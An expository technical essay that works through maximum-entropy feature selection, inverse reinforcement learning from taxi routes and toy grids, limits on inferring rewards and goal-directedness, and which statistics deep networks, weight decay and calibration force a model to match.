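There is a principled way to choose which features to use. *Minimax Entropy Principle and Its Application to Texture Modeling* (Zhu, Wu and Mumford, 1997) sets out to model visual textures such as fur, mud and cloth from one or a few photographs. An image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 variables, so estimating the distribution requires choosing a small number of features.

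Their rule follows from a short calculation. Let f be the true distribution and p the maximum-entropy model that matches its averages for a set of features S. Since log p(x) = θ·φ(x) − log Z, its average depends only on the feature averages, which are the same under f and p. Hence E_f[log p] = E_p[log p] = −H(p), and

KL(f‖p) = H(p) − H(f)

The entropy of f is fixed, so the best feature set of a given size is the one whose maximum-entropy model has the lowest entropy. One maximises entropy to build a model from each feature set and then minimises it to choose between the sets, hence "minimax". Applied to the customer replies with the shares in the data taken as f, the rule gives these figures:

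| Features | Entropy of the fitted model |
|---|---|
| Long | 1.304 |
| Polite | 1.194 |
| Polite-and-long | 1.112 |
| Polite; long | 1.111 |
| Long; polite-and-long | 1.106 |
| Polite; polite-and-long | 1.089 |

With one feature allowed, the rule picks "polite-and-long", which does almost as well alone as "polite" and "long" do together. With two allowed, it adds "polite" and reproduces the data exactly. Length therefore doesn't matter by itself, at least among these three candidates, because the exact match doesn't require "long".

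The answer also depends on the amount of data. To allow for sampling error, Zhu and colleagues add a penalty for each parameter of roughly one divided by the number of observations. Adding "polite" to "polite-and-long" lowers the entropy by 0.024. With 100 replies, the penalty is 0.010 and "polite" stays. With 40 replies in the same proportions, the penalty is 0.025, so the procedure would stop at one feature and politeness would have no inferred value in a short reply.

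They couldn't compare every possible set of texture features, so they added features one at a time, each time choosing the one they estimated would reduce entropy most. Each feature was a histogram of a filter's responses, where a filter is a small template that reacts to a local pattern such as a spot or a stripe. For a photograph of animal fur, seven filters were enough to synthesise similar-looking fur, and adding more gained very little.

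The reported gains show how much a feature's importance depends on which features are already in the model. A small spot filter had an estimated gain of 4,205.9 at the start. Once the procedure had picked a slightly larger spot filter, that gain fell to 466.0, because the two measured nearly the same thing. The gain for a filter for stripes at 120 degrees instead rose from 19.2 to 1,146.4, and that filter was the next to enter the model. Ranking the filters individually would have made it look almost irrelevant.

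The principle doesn't provide the list of candidate features. Zhu and colleagues took most of their filters from a fixed bank, modelled on cells in the visual system, and used histograms partly because people struggle to tell apart textures whose filter histograms match. The bank failed on two cloth textures. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such textures need more sophisticated features, perhaps related to the shapes of objects, and say that nobody understands in general how to design a set of features for an arbitrary application.

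The rule works only if the list of candidate features is restricted. If log f were a candidate, the rule would always select it, because that one feature lowers the entropy to H(f), the lowest possible value.

Even a sensible list can mislead, because the rule selects features only for how well they predict. Suppose the company's email system adds a legal footer to 95% of replies, regardless of content. A feature for the footer would lower the entropy by 0.495, compared with 0.274 for "polite-and-long". The procedure would pick the footer first and give it a weight of ln 19 = 2.944, the largest in the model, even though nobody at the company may care about it.

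## What can be inferred about the reward behind sequential behaviour?

Each customer reply in the running example was a single choice. A taxi driver makes many choices on one trip, and each turn determines which streets the driver can take next. Turning onto a slow road doesn't show that the driver likes slow roads, because that road may lead to a fast bridge.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from sequential behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed it for optimal behaviour, and one intended use was to find the reward that a natural system optimises. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), inferring the reward has advantages over copying the behaviour, because a reward function describes an agent's preferences succinctly and stays useful when the task changes a little,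 for example when it gains extra states.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a path, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), we know every part of this process except the reward, and we have a set of demonstrated paths.

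### Matching averages over whole paths

Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = θ·φ. The expected return is then θ·μ, where μ is the average discounted total of each feature along a path. An imitator with the same μ as the demonstrator earns the same expected return whatever θ is. This is useful in robotics, because a robot can match the demonstrator's performance without learning the reward. It also means that successful imitation is not evidence that the inferred weights are right.

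Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the approach is ambiguous in two ways. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward "explains" any behaviour. Many different policies also produce the same feature averages. They therefore chose the maximum-entropy distribution over paths with the right averages. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

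P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ)

where f(path) is the sum of the features along the path. This is an exponential family whose outputs are whole paths, so the gradient has the familiar form, the demonstrated feature totals minus the model's.

The hard part is computing the model's totals, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The algorithm avoids listing them:

1. Give the destination the value Z = 1.
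2. Work backwards. For each action in a state, multiply exp(reward) by the Z of the state that the action leads to, and add these products up to get the state's own Z.
3. Divide each action's product by the state's Z to get the probability of that action.
4. Work forwards from the starting point with these probabilities to get the expected number of visits to each state, and from these the expected feature totals.
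5. Move the weights along the gradient and repeat.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the resulting model with three routes from A to B. These could be a direct road from A to B and a second road from A to a junction, from which two more roads lead to B. If all three routes have a reward of zero, Z is 1 at B, 2 at the junction and 3 at A. The driver heads for the junction with probability 2/3 and picks each road there half the time, so each route has probability 1/3.

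Other researchers had used a model in which the driver picks each action with probability proportional to exp(best return available after it). Both roads out of A have the same best return, so the direct route has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

Suppose we record a driver who takes the direct route on 1/2 of trips and each of the other two routes on 1/4. Under the action-based model, the driver values all three routes equally. Under the maximum-entropy model, the direct route must be worth ln 2 ≈ 0.693 more than each of the others. Both models fit the records equally well, so the inferred reward depends on how we assume the driver chooses.

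### The taxi drivers of Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments. They described each route with 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After discarding trips that were too short, too cyclic or too noisy, they fitted the weights on 20% of the trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

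| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based model | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum margin planning fits weights so that the demonstrated routes are better than the alternatives by a clear margin. The maximum-entropy model scored best on both measures. Its average log-probability per trip was also higher than the action-based model's (−6.85 against −7.91), so it makes a typical recorded route nearly three times as probable.

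These tests measure prediction. The experiment can't show whether the weights are right, because nobody knows the drivers' true costs. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicts 72% of the distance.

The weights also depend on which routes are used for comparison. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues compared each recorded route only with a fixed set of reasonably good routes. As with the template library in the customer-reply example, a feature that is common among the candidate routes needs less weight to reach a given average.

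### Why random outcomes need causal entropy

Turning left reliably puts a driver on the street to the left, but many actions have less certain results. The 2008 paper handled these with an approximation that multiplies each path's exp(return) by the probability of the random events along it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example where this approximation goes wrong. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step route, or try a one-step shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100.

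Take a discount factor of 0.2. The three possible paths then have these weights:

- safe route: exp(0.2) = 1.221
- successful shortcut: 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.359
- failed shortcut: 0.5 × exp(−100), which is practically zero

After normalisation, the model gives the successful shortcut a probability of 53% and the failed one almost zero. No policy could produce these probabilities, since the shortcut fails as often as it succeeds. The model assigns them as if the agent could choose whether the shortcut succeeds, with a penalty of only ln 2 for choosing success.

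This also affects the rewards we infer. Suppose we see an agent take the safe route 99% of the time, and we know the discount factor and the −100 penalty. To fit that behaviour with the path model, we would have to set the goal's value to about −4.9, and we would mistake the agent's caution for a dislike of the goal.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed the problem by changing which entropy to maximise. The entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy adds up only the uncertainty in each action, given what the agent knows when it acts. Maximising it subject to the same feature averages gives a policy with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), where (without discounting)

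Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + E[V(next state)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

The expectation is now over values, not their exponentials. In the example, the shortcut has a Q of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 and the safe route has a Q of 0.2, so the policy takes the shortcut with probability about 10⁻²². When outcomes are certain, this policy is the same as the 2008 model's.

The 2010 paper also justifies the method without assuming that the agent is soft-optimal. Given the feature averages and the known dynamics, the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss of any predictor that uses only the information available at each step. So one can defend the policy as a cautious prediction without believing that its weights are any agent's reward.

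To test the method, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey simulated a hovering helicopter. They generated five flights of 100 time steps by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller, and inferred a cost function from these flights. When scored by the true cost, a controller optimised for the inferred cost flew at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. Maximum margin planning performed poorly, because no cost function has an optimal flight with the same features as the noisy ones. Although the true cost was available, the experiment compared how well the controllers flew rather than the cost functions themselves, and controllers optimised for two different cost functions could fly equally well.

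### Mistakes or private reasons?

Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy term lets the model treat imperfect actions as random mistakes. Economists developed a very similar method in the 1980s, about twenty years earlier, without assuming mistakes. In John Rust's model, each action comes with a "shock", a bonus or penalty that the agent sees but the researcher doesn't, and the agent always picks the action with the highest total value, including the shock.

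*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that Rust's method and maximum-causal-entropy IRL are equivalent if the reward is linear and the shocks are independent draws from the type I extreme-value distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. The same weights therefore fit an agent that often errs and an agent that never errs but has reasons we can't observe. If a taxi driver takes the slow road one time in five, the fitted reward would be the same whether the driver was careless or wanted a coffee.

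### Replacing the weighted sum with a network

Linear rewards require somebody to choose good features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network instead, which takes a description of each state and outputs its reward. The gradient splits into two factors:

∂L/∂θ = Σₛ (demonstrated visits to s − model's expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

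Raising the reward of a state makes the model visit it more, so training should raise the reward of any state that the demonstrators visited more often than the model does. Backpropagation computes which parameters to change. For a network with a single linear layer, this is the same as the 2008 method. With wider convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring states, the network can also learn spatial features that researchers previously had to design by hand.

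Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on small simulated tasks, with demonstrations that included 30% random actions. It performed about as well as the best existing methods on established benchmarks and better on one whose reward varied sharply from place to place.

A non-linear reward is more flexible, but Gleave and Toyer note that it no longer has the maximum-entropy justification, although it seems to work well in practice. The reason lies in the gradient. With fixed features, training stops when the averages of those features agree, whereas with a network it stops when the differences in visits, weighted by ∂r(s)/∂θ, sum to zero, and these weights change with the parameters. Wulfmeier and colleagues also include weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, so even this balance is not exact. We can still plot the inferred reward for each state, but we no longer have a short list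 of weights to read as preferences.

### Rewards that no demonstration can tell apart

Even with unlimited demonstrations and the correct model of how the agent chooses, many rewards remain possible.

If all paths have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step shifts every return by the same amount, so it doesn't affect behaviour. But taxi routes can have few or many road segments, so the fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment that Ziebart and colleagues found does affect behaviour, by discouraging routes made up of many short roads.

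A less obvious change is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state and replace the reward by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Along a path of T steps, nearly all the added terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If every path starts in the same place and Φ is zero at the destination, every return changes by the same amount. Random outcomes make no difference, since all actions in state s lose the same Φ(s).

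For example, suppose a driver cares only about time, and there is no discounting. Adding 5 to the reward for driving onto a bridge and subtracting 5 for driving off it would not change the driver's routes. But someone who saw only the +5 would think the driver liked the bridge.

Gleave and Toyer list scale and potential shaping as differences in reward that never change the optimal policy, so they can be ignored when the aim is to reproduce the same behaviour in the same environment. They are a bigger problem when the aim is to learn what the agent values. Restricting the form of the reward can exclude some of the alternatives, but the exclusion then comes from the researcher's choice of form rather than from the demonstrations.

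### Places where nobody went

Other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, as Gleave and Toyer point out, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrators never visited. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated two kinds of agent crossing a 6-by-6 grid, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, with some water cells that neither could enter. They then tried to infer both sets of preferences and the forbidden cells using ten unlabelled paths from each kind of agent.

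It marked the water as forbidden, correctly. It also marked several ordinary cells that neither kind of agent had any reason to visit.

This error comes from the likelihood. Any cell that no demonstrator visited is a candidate to be forbidden. Forbidding it removes only paths that nobody took, which lowers Z and raises the probability of every path that somebody took, so the fit never gets worse. Shah and colleagues use a threshold to reject small improvements, but a threshold can't distinguish a cell that the agents avoided from one that was out of their way.

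### How rational is the agent?

So far the way the agent chooses has been an assumption. If we drop it, a single pattern of behaviour fits very different rewards.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse, which can tell where it is, moves towards the cheese or away from it. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

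| How the mouse chooses | Value of cheese compared with no cheese |
|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, temperature 1 | 1.386 higher |
| Soft-optimal, temperature 2 | 2.773 higher |
| Favours low rewards as strongly as a soft-optimal mouse at temperature 1 favours high ones | 1.386 lower |
| Takes the best action 60% of the time and moves at random otherwise | Any amount higher |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | Anything |

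All five rows predict 80%. More observations of the same mouse in the same grid would only make us more certain of the 80%.

Changing the situation can distinguish some of these explanations. Suppose we offer the mouse two pieces of cheese instead of one, and it values two pieces twice as much as one. A soft-optimal mouse would then go to the cheese 94% of the time, while a mouse that moves at random on 40% of occasions would still go 80% of the time. The test depends on the assumption about value, because a soft-optimal mouse that has no use for a second piece would also stay at 80%.

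A second environment can also expose potential shaping. Suppose the taxi driver's shift can end either on the bridge or in a tunnel, equally far away. A soft-optimal driver at temperature 1 who cares only about time would end half the shifts in each place. Under the reshaped reward, the driver would keep the 5 gained for driving onto the bridge, and so would end 99.3% of shifts there.

Some ambiguity remains however many environments we use. Doubling both the reward and the temperature still leaves behaviour unchanged, and a mouse that seeks the worst outcome under a reversed reward behaves just like one that seeks the best outcome under the original. To exclude the reversed mouse, we have to assume that agents tend to pursue what they value. This is reasonable for mice and taxi drivers, but only because of what we already know about them. Combining environments also requires assuming that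 the agent has the same reward, and the same way of choosing, in all of them.

### How much does a utility explain?

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a given utility predicts what an agent does, rather than asking which utility the agent has. They base their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

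To compute MEG for a utility U, take the highest-entropy policy for each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, from the worst to the best. In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies for U, with a rationality parameter β (the inverse of the temperature) that can take any value, including negative ones. Find the β that predicts the agent's actions best, and subtract the score of a uniformly random prediction:

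MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and for sequential behaviour one adds up the terms for all the decisions.

For the mouse, let U be +1 with the cheese and −1 without it. The probability of moving towards the cheese is exp(β)/(exp(β) + exp(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

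A random prediction scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse has a MEG of 0.19 nats (units of natural logarithm). A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

Doubling U doesn't change the preferences it describes, and it doesn't change the score either, because the best β halves. This is an advantage over using the usual formula with β fixed at 1, which would score U and 2U differently. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the average log-probability would be −0.13 with U and −0.018 with 2U, wrongly suggesting that the mouse pursues 2U more strongly. For a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, the figures would be −0.53 and −0.82, so 2U would predict its behaviour worse than a coin toss.

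Because β may be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues consider this sensible because they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to happen by chance as consistent success. They mention that agents that do worse than chance could be given negative scores.

With the two-feature utility, the recorded customer replies have a MEG of 0.275 nats, which is the part of their distance from uniform that politeness and length account for. With the log-probability of the replies as the utility, MEG is 0.297 nats, their full distance from uniform. So the log f trick works here too, and it gives the highest score that the behaviour allows.

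Every deterministic policy is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions if the class of utilities is flexible enough. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goal-directedness towards things the agent's actions affect, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, rather than towards the actions themselves. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

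Even when the targets are outcomes, a step towards a goal can be mistaken for the goal itself. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome T only through an intermediate outcome S, and S contains everything about the agent's actions that is relevant to T, then the agent's score for S is at least as high as its score for T. An agent that cares only about next week will therefore seem at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week.

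### When the true reward isn't the best explanation

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent walks from the top left corner to a goal at the top right, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows it towards the cliff. They computed two scores for each policy, one for the reward used to construct it and one for the best utility over states that a small neural network could find.

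In one experiment, they varied the size of the goal and used an optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With one goal square, the network's utility scored lower than the actual reward, which can happen because the search gives only a lower bound. With larger goals, the utility scored much higher than the reward. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward, which valued all the goal squares equally. From the behaviour alone, we would infer a narrower objective than the one that produced it.

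The gap was proportionally larger for imperfect agents. In another experiment, the policies took a random action with probability ε (from 0.1 to 0.9) and the best action otherwise. At ε = 0.1, the actual reward scored 2.4, while the best utility found scored 26.1. Both scores fell almost to zero as the actions became more random.

The likely reason is the type of mistake the agent makes. A soft-optimal agent rarely makes a serious mistake, such as stepping over a cliff, whereas an agent that sometimes moves at random makes serious mistakes as readily as minor ones. The actual reward can account for even a few steps towards the cliff only if β is low, and it then predicts the rest of the agent's behaviour poorly. A wrong utility that treats the cliff as less serious can avoid this problem. So if we assume soft-optimality and the agent errs in some other way, the best-fitting utility can differ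 from the reward the agent was pursuing.

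## Which statistics must a deep network match?

Any deep network trained by maximum likelihood has a counterpart to the balance at which a reward network stops training. We learn less from this balance than from moment matching in an exponential family, because the fitted parameters partly determine which averages must agree.

### Features that move with the parameters

An energy-based model gives each output x a score f(x) and a probability

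p(x) = exp(f(x)) / Z(θ)

In an exponential family the score is θ·φ(x). In a deep energy-based model a neural network with parameters θ computes the score. The average log-likelihood is E_data[f] − log Z(θ), and the earlier differentiation still works, with ∂f/∂θᵢ in place of φᵢ:

∂L/∂θᵢ = E_data[∂f/∂θᵢ] − E_model[∂f/∂θᵢ]

The derivatives ∂f/∂θᵢ are the model's tangent features. Each one measures how fast an output's score changes as we vary one parameter. At a stationary point, where the training gradient is zero, every tangent feature has the same average under the data and the model. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, treat this as a generalised form of moment matching. They contrast it with an image model that freezes a pre-trained network and learns only the weights on its top-layer outputs. Those outputs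 are fixed features, so that model is an ordinary exponential family.

A very small network shows what changes when the features aren't fixed. Suppose we score the customer replies with one hidden unit:

f(x) = a × max(0, w₁·polite + w₂·long + c)

The unit is active on a reply if the sum inside the brackets is positive. When it is inactive, all four tangent features are zero. The averages that must agree therefore depend on which replies the unit is active on.

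| Unit active on | Averages that must agree | Polite, long | Polite, short | Impolite, long | Impolite, short | KL(data‖model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replies | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.297 |
| Polite long replies | Polite-and-long | 0.60 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.024 |
| All polite replies | Polite; polite-and-long | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The gradient is zero in every row. In the middle row, for example, w₁ = w₂ = 1, c = −1.5 and a = 3.008. No small change to these parameters improves the fit, because the unit stays inactive on the other three kinds of reply. Yet this model makes 73.3% of replies polite and 73.3% long, while in the data 80% are polite and 70% are long. So a network can reach a local optimum without matching either of the averages we started with.

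### What remains of maximum entropy

Each row of the table is the maximum-entropy distribution for its own list of averages. The same is true of any stationary point of a network whose last layer is linear, because with the earlier layers frozen, the network is an exponential family whose features are the inputs to the last layer.

In an exponential family, we choose the constraints before fitting, and maximum entropy and maximum likelihood then give the same distribution. With a deep network, we learn the constraints only from the fitted parameters, so we can't state in advance a maximum-entropy problem whose solution is the trained network, and the duality no longer holds. The log-likelihood is also no longer concave in the parameters, and training from different starting points can end at different distributions.

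The average log-likelihood at each of these stationary points still equals minus the model's entropy, so the point with the highest likelihood has the lowest entropy. Zhu and colleagues used this rule to choose texture filters. Training a deep network resembles their procedure, except that gradient descent searches for features instead of choosing from a fixed bank of filters. Both procedures favour features that predict well, including some that may matter to nobody, such as the legal footer.

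A deep model also has no fixed-size summary of the data. Fitting an exponential family requires only E_data[φ], however many examples there are, whereas fitting a deep model requires E_data[f], which is a different average for every setting of the parameters. Under the regularity conditions of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, only exponential families have a fixed-size summary.

We can see this without a network. Suppose we observe −3 and 3 and want to estimate the centre θ of the distribution they came from. For a normal distribution with known variance, the best estimate is the mean, which is 0 for this pair and also for −5 and 5. A Cauchy distribution has heavier tails, and its log-likelihood for each observation x is −ln(1 + (x − θ)²), up to a constant. The likelihood then has two equally high peaks, at θ = ±2.83 for the first pair and ±4.90 for the second, so the best estimate is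 no longer unique and the mean does not determine it.

For practical purposes, no list of averages can replace a deep network's training data. Language models produce text from a finite set of tokens, so if we limit the length, the counts of all possible texts form a summary of fixed size, but it is far too long to use.

### What the output layer has to match

Most classifiers and language models end in a softmax layer, and for that layer we can say more exactly what has to agree. Let x be the text so far, and let the hidden state h(x) be the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer. The probability of the next token k is

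p(k|x) = exp(w_k·h(x)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h(x))

where w_k is the list of output weights for token k. In an image classifier, x is an image and k is a class.

Take one training example whose correct token is y. The derivative of log p(y|x) with respect to w_k is (1 − p(k|x))·h(x) if k is the correct token and −p(k|x)·h(x) if it isn't. Adding this up over the training examples and setting the total to zero gives

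Σ h(xᵢ) over the examples where yᵢ = k = Σ p(k|xᵢ)·h(xᵢ) over all examples

The left side sums the hidden states at the positions where token k came next. The right side sums the hidden states at all positions, each weighted by the probability the model gives to k there. The two sides are equal in every coordinate of the hidden state, and therefore for every weighted sum of the coordinates.

Suppose some weighted sum of the hidden state equals 1 in French text and 0 elsewhere. Then the model's probabilities for the token "dans", summed over the French text in the training set, equal the number of times "dans" occurs there. If the layer also has a bias term (a number in the hidden state that always equals 1), the two totals also match over the whole training set.

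*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier result by Kim and colleagues that amounts to the same thing. Retraining only a network's last layer with cross-entropy loss (the negative log-likelihood of the labels) makes the network "multiaccurate" for the features in the layer below, meaning that its errors have no average correlation with any of them.

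In a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 numbers in its hidden state, the match covers 50 million averages, compared with two in the reply model. These are all averages over the inputs in the training data, so the match does not extend to text that the model has written itself. Some language models also reuse their output weights to represent the input tokens. This adds another term to the gradient, so the match is no longer exact.

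### Weight decay turns weights into mismatches

Weight decay often takes the form of a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖² on top of the average loss, where λ is its strength. The penalty contributes λw_k to the gradient of the loss, so at a stationary point with n training examples

w_k = (1/λ) × (1/n) Σᵢ (1[yᵢ = k] − p(k|xᵢ))·h(xᵢ)

where 1[yᵢ = k] equals 1 if k is the correct token and 0 otherwise. The sum on the right, divided by n, is the mismatch that training has left over. The output weights equal this mismatch divided by the decay strength. With weight decay, then, a token can have non-zero output weights only if the model fails to match some of its averages.

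Consider a model with one feature, which is present in half of the cases, and suppose that 80% of the cases with the feature are positive. The model has no bias term, so it gives a probability of 0.5 whenever the feature is absent. When it is present, the probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). With λ = 0.1, the stationary point satisfies

0.5 × (0.8 − p) = 0.1 × w

The solution is w ≈ 0.68 and p ≈ 0.664. Other decay strengths give these results:

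| Decay strength λ | Weight w | Fitted probability p | Leftover mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.238 | 0.775 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.681 | 0.664 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.133 |

If we read the weight as a utility, we would infer a preference half as strong with λ = 0.1 as with no decay from the same data. We can undo the effect if we know λ and how common the feature is, since 0.664 + 0.1 × 0.681/0.5 = 0.8.

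Comparing features with each other is harder. Suppose a second feature is present in only 5% of cases, and again 80% of those are positive. With λ = 0.1, its weight in a model with no other features would be 0.133, about a fifth of the first feature's weight. If the two features represented rules that the company's staff followed equally firmly, the rule for rare situations would look like a much weaker preference.

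In a deep network, decay also affects how the weights divide between layers. In the one-unit network above, doubling a while halving w₁, w₂ and c leaves every score unchanged, so the size of a single weight means little. *PathProx* (2022) proves that when the sum of squared weights is as small as possible for a given function, each unit of this kind has input and output weights of equal norm. *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs* (2022) splits each layer's weights into two parts, one of which affects neither the hidden states nor the output. Decay removes that part because it only adds to the penalty.

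These identities assume that the penalty is part of the loss. Some common optimisers, such as AdamW, instead shrink the weights in a separate step and rescale each gradient, so the weights also depend on that rescaling.

### A network that fits its training set perfectly

A large enough network can give every training label a probability of almost exactly 1. Then p(k|xᵢ) equals 1[yᵢ = k] on every example, and so for any function g whatsoever

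Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = k]·g(xᵢ) = Σᵢ p(k|xᵢ)·g(xᵢ)

The network now matches every statistic of its training set, including the number of polite replies to customers over 60 and the number to customers whose account number is odd. This is true whether or not the network computes anything like g. If the same input appears with several labels, no network can give each of them a probability of 1, but a network still matches every statistic if, for each input, it gives each label a probability equal to that label's share of the input's examples.

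Matching is informative only when a model could have failed to match. We could infer what the two-feature reply model's features left out from its misses, but a model that fits perfectly has no misses on the training set. Two networks with completely different hidden features can both fit perfectly, and their training-set statistics would be identical.

A perfect fit on the training set doesn't carry over to new inputs. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that when it gives cases a probability of 0.4, about 40% of them turn out positive. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) discuss why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Developers trained those networks to fit small data sets perfectly, so lowering the training loss was very different from lowering the loss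 on new images. Current models train on so much data that lowering one is nearly the same as lowering the other.

### Separable data and early stopping

If every case with the feature is positive, instead of 80% of them, no finite weight is best, because the gradient, 0.5 × (1 − p), never reaches zero. The same was true when all hundred replies were polite. Such data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights puts all the training cases with the feature on the correct side.

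If training starts at w = 0 and takes very small steps, the weight after training time t satisfies w + exp(w) = 1 + t/2, where t is the number of steps times the step size.

| Training time t | Weight w | Fitted probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 3.85 | 0.979 |
| 1,000 | 6.20 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | 8.52 | 0.9998 |

Each tenfold increase in training time eventually adds about ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the weight. The data determine the weight's sign, and its size depends on when the developer stops training.

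Early stopping has a similar effect when the data aren't separable. Without decay, plain gradient descent adds the mismatch times the step size to the weight at every step, so the final weight is the starting weight plus the sum of these updates. In the 80% example, about 66 steps of size 0.1 bring the weight to 0.68, the same weight that a decay of 0.1 gives. After the same steps, the feature present in 5% of cases would have a weight of 0.095, compared with 0.133 under decay. So early stopping isn't equivalent to any single strength of decay, and here it understates the rare feature more than decay does.

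### How much mismatch can remain?

Few large models reach a stationary point, so it is useful to know how large a mismatch can be when the loss is close to its minimum.

Let φ be a feature with values between 0 and 1, and suppose that its average in the data exceeds the model's average by Δ. We can correct the model by multiplying each output's probability by exp(s·φ(x)), for some number s, and rescaling. This operation is called tilting. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, it raises the average log-likelihood by at least sΔ − s²/8. The best choice is s = 4Δ, which gives

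improvement ≥ 2Δ²

Therefore, if no tilt by φ can improve the log-likelihood by more than ε, the mismatch is at most √(ε/2). This argument requires only that training has already achieved nearly all of the gain available from φ, so the features need not be fixed and the gradient need not be zero.

For properties of whole texts, though, the gain can be tiny. Suppose that 60% of the replies in the data are polite but only 50% of the model's are. Correcting this would lower the loss by 0.020 nats per reply, or 0.0001 nats per token if a reply has 200 tokens. A developer watching the loss would hardly notice the change. A language model can therefore have an excellent loss per token and still match the data poorly on a property we care about.

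### When minimising loss produces calibration

Calibration is also a kind of moment matching, in which the features are functions of the model's own output. For a classifier with prediction f(x) and a true label y of 0 or 1, perfect calibration means E[η(f(x))·(y − f(x))] = 0 for every function η of the prediction.

Błasiok and colleagues study "proper" losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy, for which the true probability is always a best prediction. When it is the only best prediction, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs lowers the loss. For example, if only 60% of the cases that a model puts at 70% are positive, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss. A calibrated model can still have a far higher loss than a different model.

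A version of this result also holds for models that are only nearly calibrated. For squared error, let G be the largest reduction in loss from changing each prediction v to v + η(v), where the slope of η is between −1 and 1. Let C, the calibration error, be the largest correlation between the model's errors and any function of its predictions whose values and slope are both between −1 and 1. Then C² ≤ G ≤ 2C, so the calibration error is small if and only if these changes can't reduce the loss much.

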